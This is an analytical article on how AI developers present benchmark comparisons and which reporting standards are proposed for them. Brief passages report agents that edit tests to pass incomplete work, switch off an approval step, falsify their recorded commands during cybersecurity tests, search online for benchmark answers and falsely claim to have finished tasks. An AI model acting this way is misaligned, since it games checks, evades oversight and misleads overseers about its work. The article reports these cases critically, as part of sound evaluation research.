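The scores reported for a rival can differ far more than this. On OSWorld 2.0, the benchmark of long desktop workflows, Anthropic reports 75.4% for Claude Opus 5. According to Marie, Google copied that number. Meta reports 68.3% for the same model, and OpenAI reports 70.2%.

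OpenAI explains part of the difference in a footnote. Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and the grading. OpenAI instead used a score that the benchmark's researchers obtained with the official settings, on a subset of tasks that work without internet access.

GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on that subset. It leads Opus 5 by 2.4 points if Opus 5's score is taken as 70.2%, and trails by 2.8 points if it is taken as 75.4%. OpenAI uses the 70.2% baseline and calls Astra "the world's best computer use model". That baseline is the better choice because both scores are then from the same subset, but a 2.4-point lead on about a hundred tasks is weak evidence for that claim.

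All these scores give partial credit, but Meta also reports the share of tasks that each model completed in full. Muse Spark 1.3 trails Opus 5 by 66.9% to 68.3% with partial credit and leads by 32.0% to 31.4% when only fully completed tasks count. Meta published both results, but a less careful developer could have published only the second.

The largest discrepancy is on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows from start to finish.

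| Model | Anthropic's figure | OpenAI's figure | Meta's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 18.1% | 46.7% |

Marie thinks differences this large are unlikely to reflect the models alone, and suspects the benchmark's revision, scaffold, tools, budgets, scoring, or some combination of them. Meta measured 49.6% for Muse Spark 1.3, which would be a lead of 22.7 points over Anthropic's figure for Opus 5, but Opus 5 is ahead by 0.7 points in Meta's table. Comparing Muse Spark's score with the 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's table is just as unreliable. Opus 5 ranks ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in all three tables, so the order of models can hold across tables even when the percentages mean little outside their own table.

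### Weak baselines and missing rivals

A rival is easier to beat if it is older or had less time or computing power. On OpenAI's test of 20 recent browser vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0%, about seven times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5%. But the test stopped each attempt after 300 turns, and OpenAI notes that Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Compared with that score, Astra's is 3.4 times as high.

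Meta's table compares Muse Spark 1.3 at "max" reasoning effort with Muse Spark 1.2 at "xhigh". The DeepSWE score rises from 55.0% to 75.4%. Meta presents max effort as a feature of the new version, so users do get the whole improvement, but some of it may come from computing for longer rather than from a better model. Google's rule in May was to show rivals' scores at their highest effort, or the best available score if nobody had published one at that setting.

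A baseline is also weak if only one side gets a scaffold that suits it. On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions similar to those in its Codex product, telling it, for example, to follow a project's conventions and avoid unnecessary test files. OpenAI says it didn't optimize this prompt for the benchmark, and it mentions the prompt only for Astra. Any advantage wasn't enough to put Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5, which scored slightly higher on both parts of the benchmark.

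A comparison may omit a strong rival. If OpenAI had included Muse Spark 1.3, using Meta's figure, GPT-6 Astra would have been second on DeepSWE. Meta's table omits Fable 5.1 and every Gemini model. Google's table, as catalogued by the site Tabbit, has no column for Fable 5.1 or Muse Spark. Timing explains much of this, because nobody can run a full set of tests on a model released the day before, but it doesn't explain why Meta left out Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google had released three weeks earlier.

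OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three life-science benchmarks because they refuse most of the questions. This is fair, since a score near zero would measure caution instead of knowledge. But the only other model OpenAI lists beside Astra on those benchmarks is its own GPT-5.6 Sol, and the footnote doesn't explain why Claude Opus 5 and Gemini are missing too. On ScreenSpot-Pro, OpenAI's score for Fable 5 is from Mythos, a configuration of the same model with fewer safeguards. This gives the rival a better chance, though most customers can't buy the system that earned the score.

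Restricting a comparison to open or smaller models has a similar effect. Google's DeepSWE row also includes GPT-5.6 Terra (69.6%) and Claude Sonnet 5 (53.8%). If Google had shown only those two, Gemini 3.8 Flash would have led by 4.1 points instead of trailing Opus 5 by 0.3. Such a comparison helps readers who need a cheap model or one they can run on their own machines, as long as the claim is "best in its price range" or "best open model". Google sometimes doesn't name the rival. On a test of repairing vulnerable code, it reports 47.2% for its cybersecurity model and 47.8% for "a leading frontier model", so nobody outside Google can check the comparison.

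Finally, a developer can write the benchmark itself. It then decides which tasks count and can work towards them during development, which its rivals can't do. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score on all four capability tests labelled as internal in OpenAI's table. One of the four is a coding test. Astra came first on two of the other five coding tests in the table, although OpenAI calls it "the best model for software engineering to date". Its lead on the internal tests may not be deliberate, because a company naturally tests the skills it has worked on. Developers also don't always lead on their own benchmarks. On Meta's internal index of how well agents follow instructions, its Muse Spark 1.3 scored 57.8, behind both Opus 5 (59.1) and GPT-5.6 Sol (60.5).

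### Copying a score or running the rival again

Marie doesn't object to copying scores in principle. If the table names the source and the test was the same, a copied score can be better than a new run by someone who doesn't know how to set up the rival's model. The model's maker knows which tools and settings suit it, and wants a high score. But two companies seldom run a benchmark in the same way, as the AutomationBench scores show.

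Rerunning a rival's system puts both systems through the same test, but the tester has little reason to spend weeks tuning a competitor's setup. Marie calls this the problem of asymmetry, in which the new model may get a thorough configuration search, the latest scaffold and the highest effort, while its rivals are reported with older, rounded or lower-effort scores.

In April 2026, Meta adopted a rule that partly corrects for this. For each rival, it used the better of the score the rival's maker had reported and the score Meta obtained through the rival's public interface. If the two measurements have independent errors, each with a standard error of 3 points, the higher one will be about 1.7 points too high on average, which makes a lead harder to show. A lead under this rule is therefore more believable than one over a single measurement.

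Meta made an exception for coding and agentic benchmarks, using the rival's self-reported score and running its own test only if there was none. Meta acknowledges that its tools and prompts might not suit other companies' models, which seems to be the reason for the exception. This protects rivals from being tested in a poor setup, but it also means that each system ran in a different scaffold on the benchmarks where scaffolds matter most.

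Marie reports that for Muse Spark 1.3 in September, Meta chose rivals' scores from its own tests, official leaderboards and the rivals' disclosures. On OSWorld 2.0, the April rule would have required Anthropic's 75.4% for Opus 5, and Muse Spark 1.3 would have trailed by 8.5 points instead of 1.4. But that score came from modified tasks, so Meta's lower baseline may well be fairer. On AutomationBench, Meta printed 50.3% for Opus 5. If it had used Anthropic's figure of 26.9%, Muse Spark 1.3 would have ranked first. The table may have other faults, but Meta does not seem to have picked the weakest baseline each time.

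A developer could also add a column to its table and report both scores for each rival, one copied and one from the developer's own test. The gap between them would show readers how much the setup matters.

### The best of five equal systems

A lead can appear even when nobody chooses a weak baseline, because the top score on a list is usually partly due to luck.

Suppose five systems are equally good and each score has an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard error of 3 points. Write Φ(x) for the probability that one error is at most x standard errors. As with the best of several trials in *Show Your Work*, the largest of n errors is at most x with probability Φ(x)ⁿ. The average of the largest error, in standard errors, is therefore

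c(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the height of the bell curve at x. For five systems c(5) is 1.16, so the top score lies on average 1.16 × 3, or about 3.5 points, above the true value that all five share.

| Number of equal systems | c(n) | Average excess of the top score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 points |
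| 50 | 2.25 | 6.7 points |

When five systems are equally good, the second-highest score averages 0.50 standard errors above their true value, so the top scorer leads by about 2 points without being any better.

Errors that the systems share cancel out in the distance between the top score and the group's mean, as they do in a paired comparison. When the errors of any two systems have a correlation of ρ, the average distance is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5, it falls from 3.5 to 2.5 points.

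On DeepSWE, the top five models scored between 72.7% and 75.4%, a range of 2.7 points. With the standard error of 1.3 points estimated above for luck alone, five equally good systems would have an average range of 3.0 points (2.33 × 1.3), so chance can account for the order of the top five.

Selecting which benchmarks to report can produce a lead in the same way as selecting which rival systems to include. Suppose two equally good systems are tested on ten benchmarks, and the difference between their scores has a standard error of 3 points on each. Each system will score higher on about five. If one developer reports only the benchmarks its system won, the average lead will be about 3 × √(2/π), or 2.4 points. With five equally good systems, each has a one-in-five chance of coming first on any given benchmark and a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, of coming first on at least one of the ten, so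 nearly every developer could claim state of the art on something.

Meta and OpenAI both disclosed their losses in September. Of the 11 benchmarks in Meta's table, Muse Spark 1.3 has the highest score on four, ties for first on one, loses on five, and has a split result on OSWorld 2.0. The table supports Meta's description of the model's coding performance as competitive with frontier models. OpenAI was more selective in its text than in its table. In the opening, it calls Astra state of the art in six fields but doesn't mention that Fable 5.1 beat Astra on Humanity's Last Exam, 65.0% to 57.2%, or on a general index from Artificial Analysis, 65.7 to 61.2.

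OpenAI also states that its scores are the maximum at any reasoning effort. That is a fair way to show what a model can do if effort makes a real difference, but if several settings perform about equally well, picking the best result raises the score slightly by chance. The effect on a lead depends on whether the rival's score is also the best of several.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also select among versions of its own model before anyone else sees a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, where people submit a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead over another model means winning about 64% of the votes between the two.

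The researchers combined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. They found that a few developers had tested several private variants at once and were free to publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Google tested 10 private variants on the main leaderboard and Meta tested 27, shortly before it released Llama 4. Meta tested 16 more on the leaderboard for models that process images. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but they disclose this.

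To measure the benefit, they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena, the site's operator, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the study's point. Even though neither score is wrong, a developer who may keep the higher of the two gains from the noise.

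The main dispute is over the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it and report two different results, about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operator's side, argues that the simulation draws scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers chose, and that this width determines the result. The operator's own simulation, which used real voting data, produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

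A rough calculation supports the operator. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the share of wins has a standard error of 0.5/√3,000, or 0.9 percentage points, which is about 6.3 points on the Elo scale. The best score among 50 identical variants would then be too high by an average of 2.25 × 6.3, or 14 points, and the best among 27 by about 13 points. The gain is larger with fewer votes. The two copies of Aya-Vision-8B had margins of error of about 21 points, and at that precision the best of 27 would gain about 21 points.

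When the variants really differ, the gain can be larger and isn't an error in the same sense. The Arena's operator considers this harmless because a benchmark should help developers find their best model, which is reasonable as far as the Arena is concerned. But a developer who tests 27 variants can pick the one Arena voters like most, and a rival who tests only one has no such choice, so a comparison of their scores partly measures how many variants each tried.

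The Arena's operator said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customized for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). The operator then added the publicly released version as a separate model.

The study also found that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the site's data, while the developers of 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The operator points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts, with answers judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the Arena itself.

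Singh and colleagues asked the operator to publish every private result and to limit each developer to a few variants at a time, for example three. The operator did neither. The current rules, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several private variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its test is complete. But testing of a public model can't be stopped once it has begun.

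Arena's rules address the luck involved in choosing a variant. If a developer tested a model anonymously before releasing it, its score is preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. New votes are independent of the luck that made the developer choose that variant, so a score based on them alone would be free of this bias. A developer who wants an early score must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if it differs. These rules don't remove the advantage of having tried more variants.

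### Web agents on new tasks

Testing agents again on tasks their developers haven't used is the counterpart of collecting fresh votes on the Arena. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) did this for agents that operate websites in *An Illusion of Progress*. Some developers had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark covering 15 websites, with tasks largely generated by a language model.

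The researchers built a very simple agent that searches Google, opens a page from the results and looks for the answer there. It solved 51% of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks. Including this agent as a baseline would have shown that a score of 90% was much less impressive than it seemed.

They then compiled Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had people judge the work of six agents. At least two people judged each attempt, and a third settled disagreements.

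| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |

SeeAct dates from early 2024 and is the oldest and simplest of the six. Xue and colleagues conclude that many newer agents do worse than SeeAct. Each score has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so it is safer to say that the bottom four can't be told apart. That is still embarrassing for developers who had reported high scores for newer agents, and they would have found it out earlier by comparing their agents with SeeAct on the same tasks. Operator and Claude Computer Use 3.7 are clearly better than the rest, but the 5-point gap between the two could be due to chance.

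The fall from about 90% to 30% has several causes. The new tasks are harder, since the simple search agent solved only 22% of a sample of them. The researchers also told the agents not to use Google Search, which ruled out the shortcut that had often worked on WebVoyager. The scoring was also stricter. WebVoyager's automatic judge, a language model, agreed with people only 74% to 79% of the time and often accepted agents' false claims that they had finished. Xue and colleagues suggest this contributed to the high score reported for Browser Use. Their experiment doesn't separate these causes, so it can't show how much of the earlier 90% was due to easy tasks and how much to lenient scoring.

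Kapoor and colleagues later used the same benchmark to compare the SeeAct and Browser-Use scaffolds, testing 12 models in 22 combinations. The best result was 42.3%, for GPT-5 in SeeAct. Operator had earlier scored 61.3%, but they didn't test it, and the websites may have changed between the two tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 38.3% in Browser-Use, while Claude Computer Use 3.7 had scored 56.3% in the earlier test. A developer whose new web agent solves 60% of these tasks could therefore report a lead over Claude 3.7 of about 4 points or about 22, depending on which published score they cite.

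## What reporting standards ask for

Nobody requires a developer to say where a baseline score came from, so a developer can pick the weaker of two published scores for a rival. Researchers, conference organizers and government institutes have proposed rules for what a benchmark report should contain. Most are voluntary, and the few that carry a penalty don't cover launch announcements.

### Rules for the benchmark itself

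*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for people who build benchmarks. The checklist covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that a pass reflects real success. The reporting part calls for confidence intervals, an account of known faults, and scores for people and for trivial agents, such as one that does nothing. Trivial agents can expose serious faults, as on τ-bench's airline tasks, where an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the time because the correct outcome in some tasks is to leave the database unchanged.

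This checklist is voluntary. It still has some influence, since Kapoor and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues as a basis for choosing the nine benchmarks on their leaderboard.

Ganhotra proposed a broader rule in November 2026, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every score would come with a record of how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks they removed, what unstated requirements the tests contain, how the organizers handled leaked answers, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the organizers would also publish a separate score for only those tasks.

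Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal programming benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not give scores for other companies' models or describe what the benchmark contains. The proposal appears in an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, and is not binding.

### Two forms for describing a scaffold

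Zhang and colleagues want every agent score to come with a "Harness Card", a description of the scaffold in seven layers. The table lists the main items in each layer and the entries for the full scaffold from their experiment.

| Layer | What the developer states | Entry for the full scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Isolation, file and network access, step and time limits | 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
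| Tool | Tool list, error format, errors that trigger a retry | Task-relevant tools, structured errors |
| Context | Input limit, treatment of older steps, lasting memory | 32,000 tokens, summaries, five retrieved steps |
| Scheduling | Agent loop, retries, delegation, stopping rule | Three tries, return to an earlier state |
| Observability | Logs, and whether anyone can audit failures later | Full logs, ten saved states |
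| Verification | How the software reads and checks the output | Self-checks, full validation, anomaly detection |
| Governance | Permissions, handling of secrets, human approval | List of permitted tools |

They also propose three measurements from the logs: how often an agent recovers from an error within a few steps, how much relevant information stays in the model's input, and how many steps pass before a correction reaches the model. They didn't calculate any of these for their own experiment, so it isn't yet clear how useful the measurements are.

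A card written at publication can't describe a scaffold that changes during a run. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) therefore proposes a form with 15 mandatory fields, three of which apply to each run. The developer records the configuration at the start, every material change during the run, and the configuration and outcome at the end. In the paper's example, an agent edits a test to accept incomplete work, gives a new tool permission to write files, and then switches off the approval step that governed the tool.

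The other fields identify the model and scaffold, describe eight components of the scaffold, and list the parts that may change. Gertler and colleagues separate the sandbox, which limits what an agent can reach, from the permissions, which determine what it may do there without asking. An agent can delete a user's files without leaving its sandbox, and a report with one line for "security" wouldn't show which protection had failed.

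The change record must be stored where the agent can't edit it. During OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, agents shared ways to make the recorded commands differ from the ones they had run. Gertler and colleagues cite an independent investigation that found small falsifications of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

The evidence cited to show that scaffolds matter is uneven. One example is a sixfold difference on SWE-Bench Mobile, where Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of 50 tasks (2%) in OpenCode and six (12%) in Cursor. If each agent ran once, a gap of five tasks can't reach significance in a paired test. A better example is a package of scaffold changes that raised the number of solved SWE-bench Verified tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. That gain would be significant regardless of which tasks were solved before and after the changes.

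No law requires either form. Gertler and colleagues examined AI laws in the EU, Colorado, South Korea and California and found that they require documentation for certain systems, but no common record of the scaffold. They expect pressure to come from leaderboards that refuse undocumented entries and from large institutions that refuse to buy undocumented products.

### Conference checklists

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires a checklist with every paper and rejects papers that lack one without reviewing them. Authors state whether they report error bars, what kind of variation the bars cover, and how much compute each experiment used. They may answer "no" if they give a reason, so they can comply without repeating any runs.

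The Association for Computational Linguistics has a checklist that requires authors to say whether a result is a maximum, a mean or a single run. A developer who did this for every number in a launch table would disclose more than many do, but these rules apply only to people who submit papers.

### Official guidance

NIST, the US standards institute, released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* on January 30, 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organizations that develop, deploy or test AI, including agents. The comment period ended on March 31. As of early December 2026, NIST's list of updates included no final version, so the January draft is probably still the latest text.

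*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST's draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond what a benchmark covers. The draft also treats internet access as an important decision, because a model may find the answers online. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (Princeton University, 2026) also mentions the number of attempts per task, results for individual tasks, and, as an emerging practice, the release of transcripts.

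The Princeton researchers think the draft is too lenient about repeated runs, which it treats mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repetition to be a basic requirement, and used five runs per task in their own study of 14 models. In that study, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability barely improved. Requiring repeated runs makes sense for a claim that an agent is dependable, since one run can't show that. For a claim about average scores, the number of runs can depend on the size of the lead.

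A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, recommends statistical models that explicitly estimate variation between questions. NIST illustrates the method with results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. In many cases, the method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes from nine countries and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It builds on the NIST draft and is meant for outside testers. It recommends scoring all models by the same rules, but allows different prompts and settings when the aim is to find each model's best performance. It also recommends that testers who adjust a prompt between runs record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

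The network's advice is of limited use for state-of-the-art claims about agents because it covers neither agent tests nor how to interpret results. A footnote mentions the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is stricter and requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible. But signing the code is voluntary, and the requirement is in its safety and security chapter and was not written for the scores companies publish when they launch a model.

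### The proposals side by side

A dash means that the proposal has no specific item on the subject.

| Proposal | Runs and intervals | Tasks and version | Scaffold | Effort and cost | Baselines | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Confidence intervals | Known faults, plan for updates | Whether the test is of a model or a whole agent | – | People and trivial agents | – |
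| Ganhotra's audit trail | Remaining uncertainty | Review results, leakage checks, score on cleaner tasks | – | – | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues' card and grid | Variance across models and scaffolds | Same tasks for all | Seven layers | Step and time limits | Same scaffold, or several for every model | Which logs exist |
| Gertler and colleagues' form | – | – | Eight components, changes during a run | Time and resource limits | – | Trace sources, record of changes |
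| NeurIPS checklist | Error bars and what they cover | Data used | Settings needed to understand the results | Computing used | Which baselines the released code reproduces | – |
| NIST's draft | Attempts per task, intervals or standard errors | What the benchmark measures | Test settings | Cost control | Comparability across models | Transcripts, as an emerging practice |

Baseline scores are the weakest part of a model's launch table, because the table doesn't show who measured a rival's score or whether a higher one was available.

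### How often researchers comply

The few audits that count reporting omissions found many. *Show Your Work* sampled 50 conference papers and found that none reported everything on its list. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers on language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and problems with outcome validity in seven.

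Kapoor and colleagues looked for earlier tests of the models on their leaderboard, counting some models more than once because they have several effort settings. On the seven benchmarks where outside results existed or were possible, earlier work had used an agent scaffold to test 34 of the 84 combinations of model and benchmark. The existing scores were often hard to compare. Earlier work had run four or more of the models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

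Kapoor and colleagues also published all their logs, a total of 2.5 billion tokens. In the logs, some agents searched online for the benchmark's answers instead of solving the task, and others booked flights with the wrong credit card. A table of scores would have shown the searches as successes and would not have shown how harmful the payment errors could be.

These audits cover papers and benchmarks, not product launches. There is little reason to expect company announcements to do better, since they don't go through conference reviewers, who can ask for a confidence interval.

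### What ten runs cost

The usual objection to repeated runs is their cost. At the prices Kapoor and colleagues paid on Online Mind2Web, ten runs would cost $1,710 for GPT-5 in SeeAct and $15,770 for Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use.

Programming tasks can be cheaper. Zhang and colleagues list a total cost of $215.79 for their nine combinations of model and scaffold on 100 tasks, but don't make clear whether that covers one run of each combination or both. Each attempt therefore cost about 24 or 12 cents. At those rates, ten runs of all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks would cost about $1,200 or $600.

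A complete launch table costs far more. Running five systems ten times each on ten benchmarks takes 500 runs, which would cost about $86,000 to $790,000 at the two Online Mind2Web prices. Companies that train leading models can afford this, but most university groups can't. Even the lower figure is more than twice what Kapoor and colleagues spent on their whole study.

Fewer than ten runs are often enough, though. With the typical spread measured on SWE-bench Verified, four runs of each system can detect a 3-point lead on the same tasks.

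Paired tests can detect smaller leads from the runs a developer already has. In *OpenGameEval*, pairing halved the smallest detectable lead for a typical pair of models. The same reduction without pairing would have taken about four times as many tasks. To use a paired test, the developer only has to keep the verdict on each task.

Testers can also save money by repeating only the unstable tasks. Suppose an agent always gets the same verdict on 70 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and has an even chance of passing each of the other 30. The score from one run then has a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.25)/100, or 2.7 points. Averaging ten full runs reduces this to 0.9 points but takes 1,000 attempts. Running each unstable task ten times and each of the others once gives the same precision with 370 attempts. The tester then averages the results within each task before averaging across tasks, so that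 the repeated tasks don't get ten times the weight.

It is hard to find the unstable tasks without distorting the score. A tester might run every task twice, keep the result if the two runs agree, and make ten new attempts if they disagree. A task with a 90% chance of success passes both runs 81% of the time, and the tester then records it as 100%. The runs disagree 18% of the time, and the new attempts then average 90%. The expected result for this task is 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.9, or 97.2%, which is 7.2 points too high. For a task with a 10% chance, the expected result is 7.2 points too low. A strong agent has more tasks of the first kind, so this method would inflate its overall score.

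The tester can avoid the bias by using the early runs only to decide how many attempts each task needs, then scoring new attempts at every task. Two early runs are too few, because they will give the same result on about half of the tasks that the agent has an even chance of passing. Five runs will all give the same result on only about one in 16 of those tasks. A developer who has tested earlier versions of an agent probably has early results already, and an outsider could roughly estimate how many attempts each task needs from published logs of similar agents.

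The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. Pairing has no obvious drawback, but repeating selected tasks is riskier, and developers who do it should publish their selection rule.

### Trade secrets

Companies also object that describing the scaffold would help competitors. Gertler and colleagues accept that some design choices are commercially sensitive, but distinguish describing a scaffold from releasing it in full. A developer can state that an agent had 100 steps, three retries and a web browser without publishing any code or private prompts. They compare this to software suppliers' component lists, which made supply chains easier to audit even though the lists were incomplete.

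A list of settings can show that two agents took different tests, but it isn't enough to reproduce a score. To make that possible, Gertler and colleagues want developers to keep the underlying files and let authorized auditors see them. The developer can publish a hash of each file, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor who later receives the file can use the hash to check that it is the one used in the test.

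This compromise has a gap, because neither scaffold form requires the wording of the prompt. The Harness Card's minimum fields don't include it, and Gertler and colleagues require only the sources of an agent's standing instructions, the order in which it loads them and the conditions that activate them. Yet in the experiment with 432 configurations, information about the task affected scores more than anything else the researchers varied. A developer who wants to keep a prompt private could at least state whether it contains advice written for the benchmark.

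The objection is weaker when the claim is about a model, because the developer can run the model in a public scaffold, publish everything about that run, and keep its own product private.

### Sound rankings from unsound scores

Some of this disclosure would matter less if benchmarks ranked systems correctly even when the percentages were wrong. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that they often do. Quanta Magazine quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers reused the same test data for years, against the advice of statistics textbooks, and the scores stopped being good estimates of performance elsewhere. But the rankings stayed mostly correct, and researchers needed only the rankings to know which methods to build on.

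Image recognition provides strong evidence that model rankings carry over to new data. On the new ImageNet test set, scores fell but the order of the models held. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset about as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different from it, and trained well-known model designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

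Hardt's later work suggests that the argument is weaker for language models. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Hardt and two colleagues tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks. As released, the models ranked differently on different benchmarks, even when the benchmarks covered similar skills. The rankings agreed much better after every model received the same extra training for each benchmark, so the original scores had partly measured how well each model was prepared.

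Scaffolds create a similar problem for agents, but the evidence of reversals is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found six reversals in nine comparisons, but many of the six could be luck. They also cite a search tool that reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, but they report that it adds 2.1 to 2.2 points to each model's score. Giving the tool to both models could therefore change their order only if their scores were within 0.1 points of each other, which is less than one task. The evidence is clearer on Online Mind2Web, where the Browser-Use and SeeAct scaffolds favoured different companies' models.

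Sometimes the ranking stays the same even when scores change a lot. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, GPT-5 fell from 46% in SWE-Agent to 12% in the generalist scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also lost 34 points, so its 22-point lead over GPT-5 didn't change. However, o4-mini lost nearly 48 points, so it fell almost 14 points relative to the other two.

Hardt's evidence comes from models run on the same test under the same conditions. It supports trusting the ranking on a leaderboard that runs every model in the same scaffold, at least when the gaps are wide. It offers little support for the ranking in a launch table where each company's model ran in a different scaffold, and none for a 2-point lead that another run might reverse.

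### A minimum form for a state-of-the-art claim

No single proposal covers a whole claim, but a developer could combine them on one page. The entries below are for an invented example in which an agent, Heron, and its rival, Osprey, are tested on a benchmark of desktop tasks called B.

| Line | Entry for Heron | Where the line comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Heron scores higher than Osprey on B; no claim about computer use in general | Smith, on the NIST draft's advice to qualify claims |
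| Tasks | All 400 tasks of version 1.2, from 20 applications | Miller |
| Faulty tasks | Review found 12; without them, Heron 80.5%, Osprey 77.0% | Ganhotra |
| Leakage | Tasks public since March 2026; no check for memorized answers | Ganhotra |
| Attempts | One per task in each run; mean of five runs | Association for Computational Linguistics checklist |
| Result | Heron 78.4%, Osprey 74.9% | Miller |
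| Lead and margin | 3.5 points; ±1.5 for these tasks, ±2.7 for similar tasks, from paired results | Miller |
| Scaffold | Same public scaffold for both; 100 steps, three retries, screenshots only | Zhang and colleagues |
| Changes during runs | None; hashes match at start and end | Gertler and colleagues |
| Effort and cost | Highest setting for both; $1.10 per attempt for Heron, $0.90 for Osprey | Kapoor and colleagues |
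| Machine | Four processor cores and 8 GB of memory per task | NeurIPS checklist |
| Baseline | Heron's developer ran Osprey; Osprey's maker reports 76.0% in its own scaffold | Marie |
| Rivals left out | Two models released in the past week | Marie |
| Logs | Transcripts and verdicts for all 4,000 attempts | Princeton University, on the NIST draft |

The attempts for this page would cost $4,000. The result is fragile because Heron's lead falls to 2.4 points when the baseline is the 76.0% from Osprey's maker, and that is less than the margin for similar tasks. Two rivals are also missing, so the developer can say that Heron beat Osprey in this test, but not yet that it beats every other system.

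## What developers disclose and what outside testers find

Google and Meta already publish some of the information on the invented page for Heron. Google described in May 2026 how it had tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and its rivals, and Meta did the same for Muse Spark in April. Both explain their attempts, scaffolds and sources of rivals' scores, but neither includes a margin of error in its written method.

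### How Google and Meta test

| Item | Google, May 2026 | Meta, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that count | One, with no voting or parallel attempts, unless noted | One, unless noted |
| Repeated runs | Five on OSWorld-Verified and SWE-bench Pro, "multiple" on smaller benchmarks | 15 on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, four on SWE-bench Pro, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench Pro |
| Intervals | None | None |
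| Scaffold for programming | Internal version of Antigravity on SWE-bench Pro, Terminus-2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command line and file tool on SWE-bench, command line only on Terminal-Bench |
| Rivals' reasoning effort | Highest setting with a published score | Highest setting |
| Rivals' scores | Self-reported by default | Better of self-reported and Meta's own, but self-reported first for coding and agents |

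Reporting confidence intervals would have taken almost no extra work, because both companies repeated their runs and already had the data. Suppose a model scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified and luck accounts for 40% of the variance. Meta's 15 attempts per problem would then estimate the score on those 500 tasks to within about 0.6 points, but the margin for similar programming tasks in general would still be 2.8 points. A reader who sees only "averaged over 15 attempts" cannot tell how different those two margins are.

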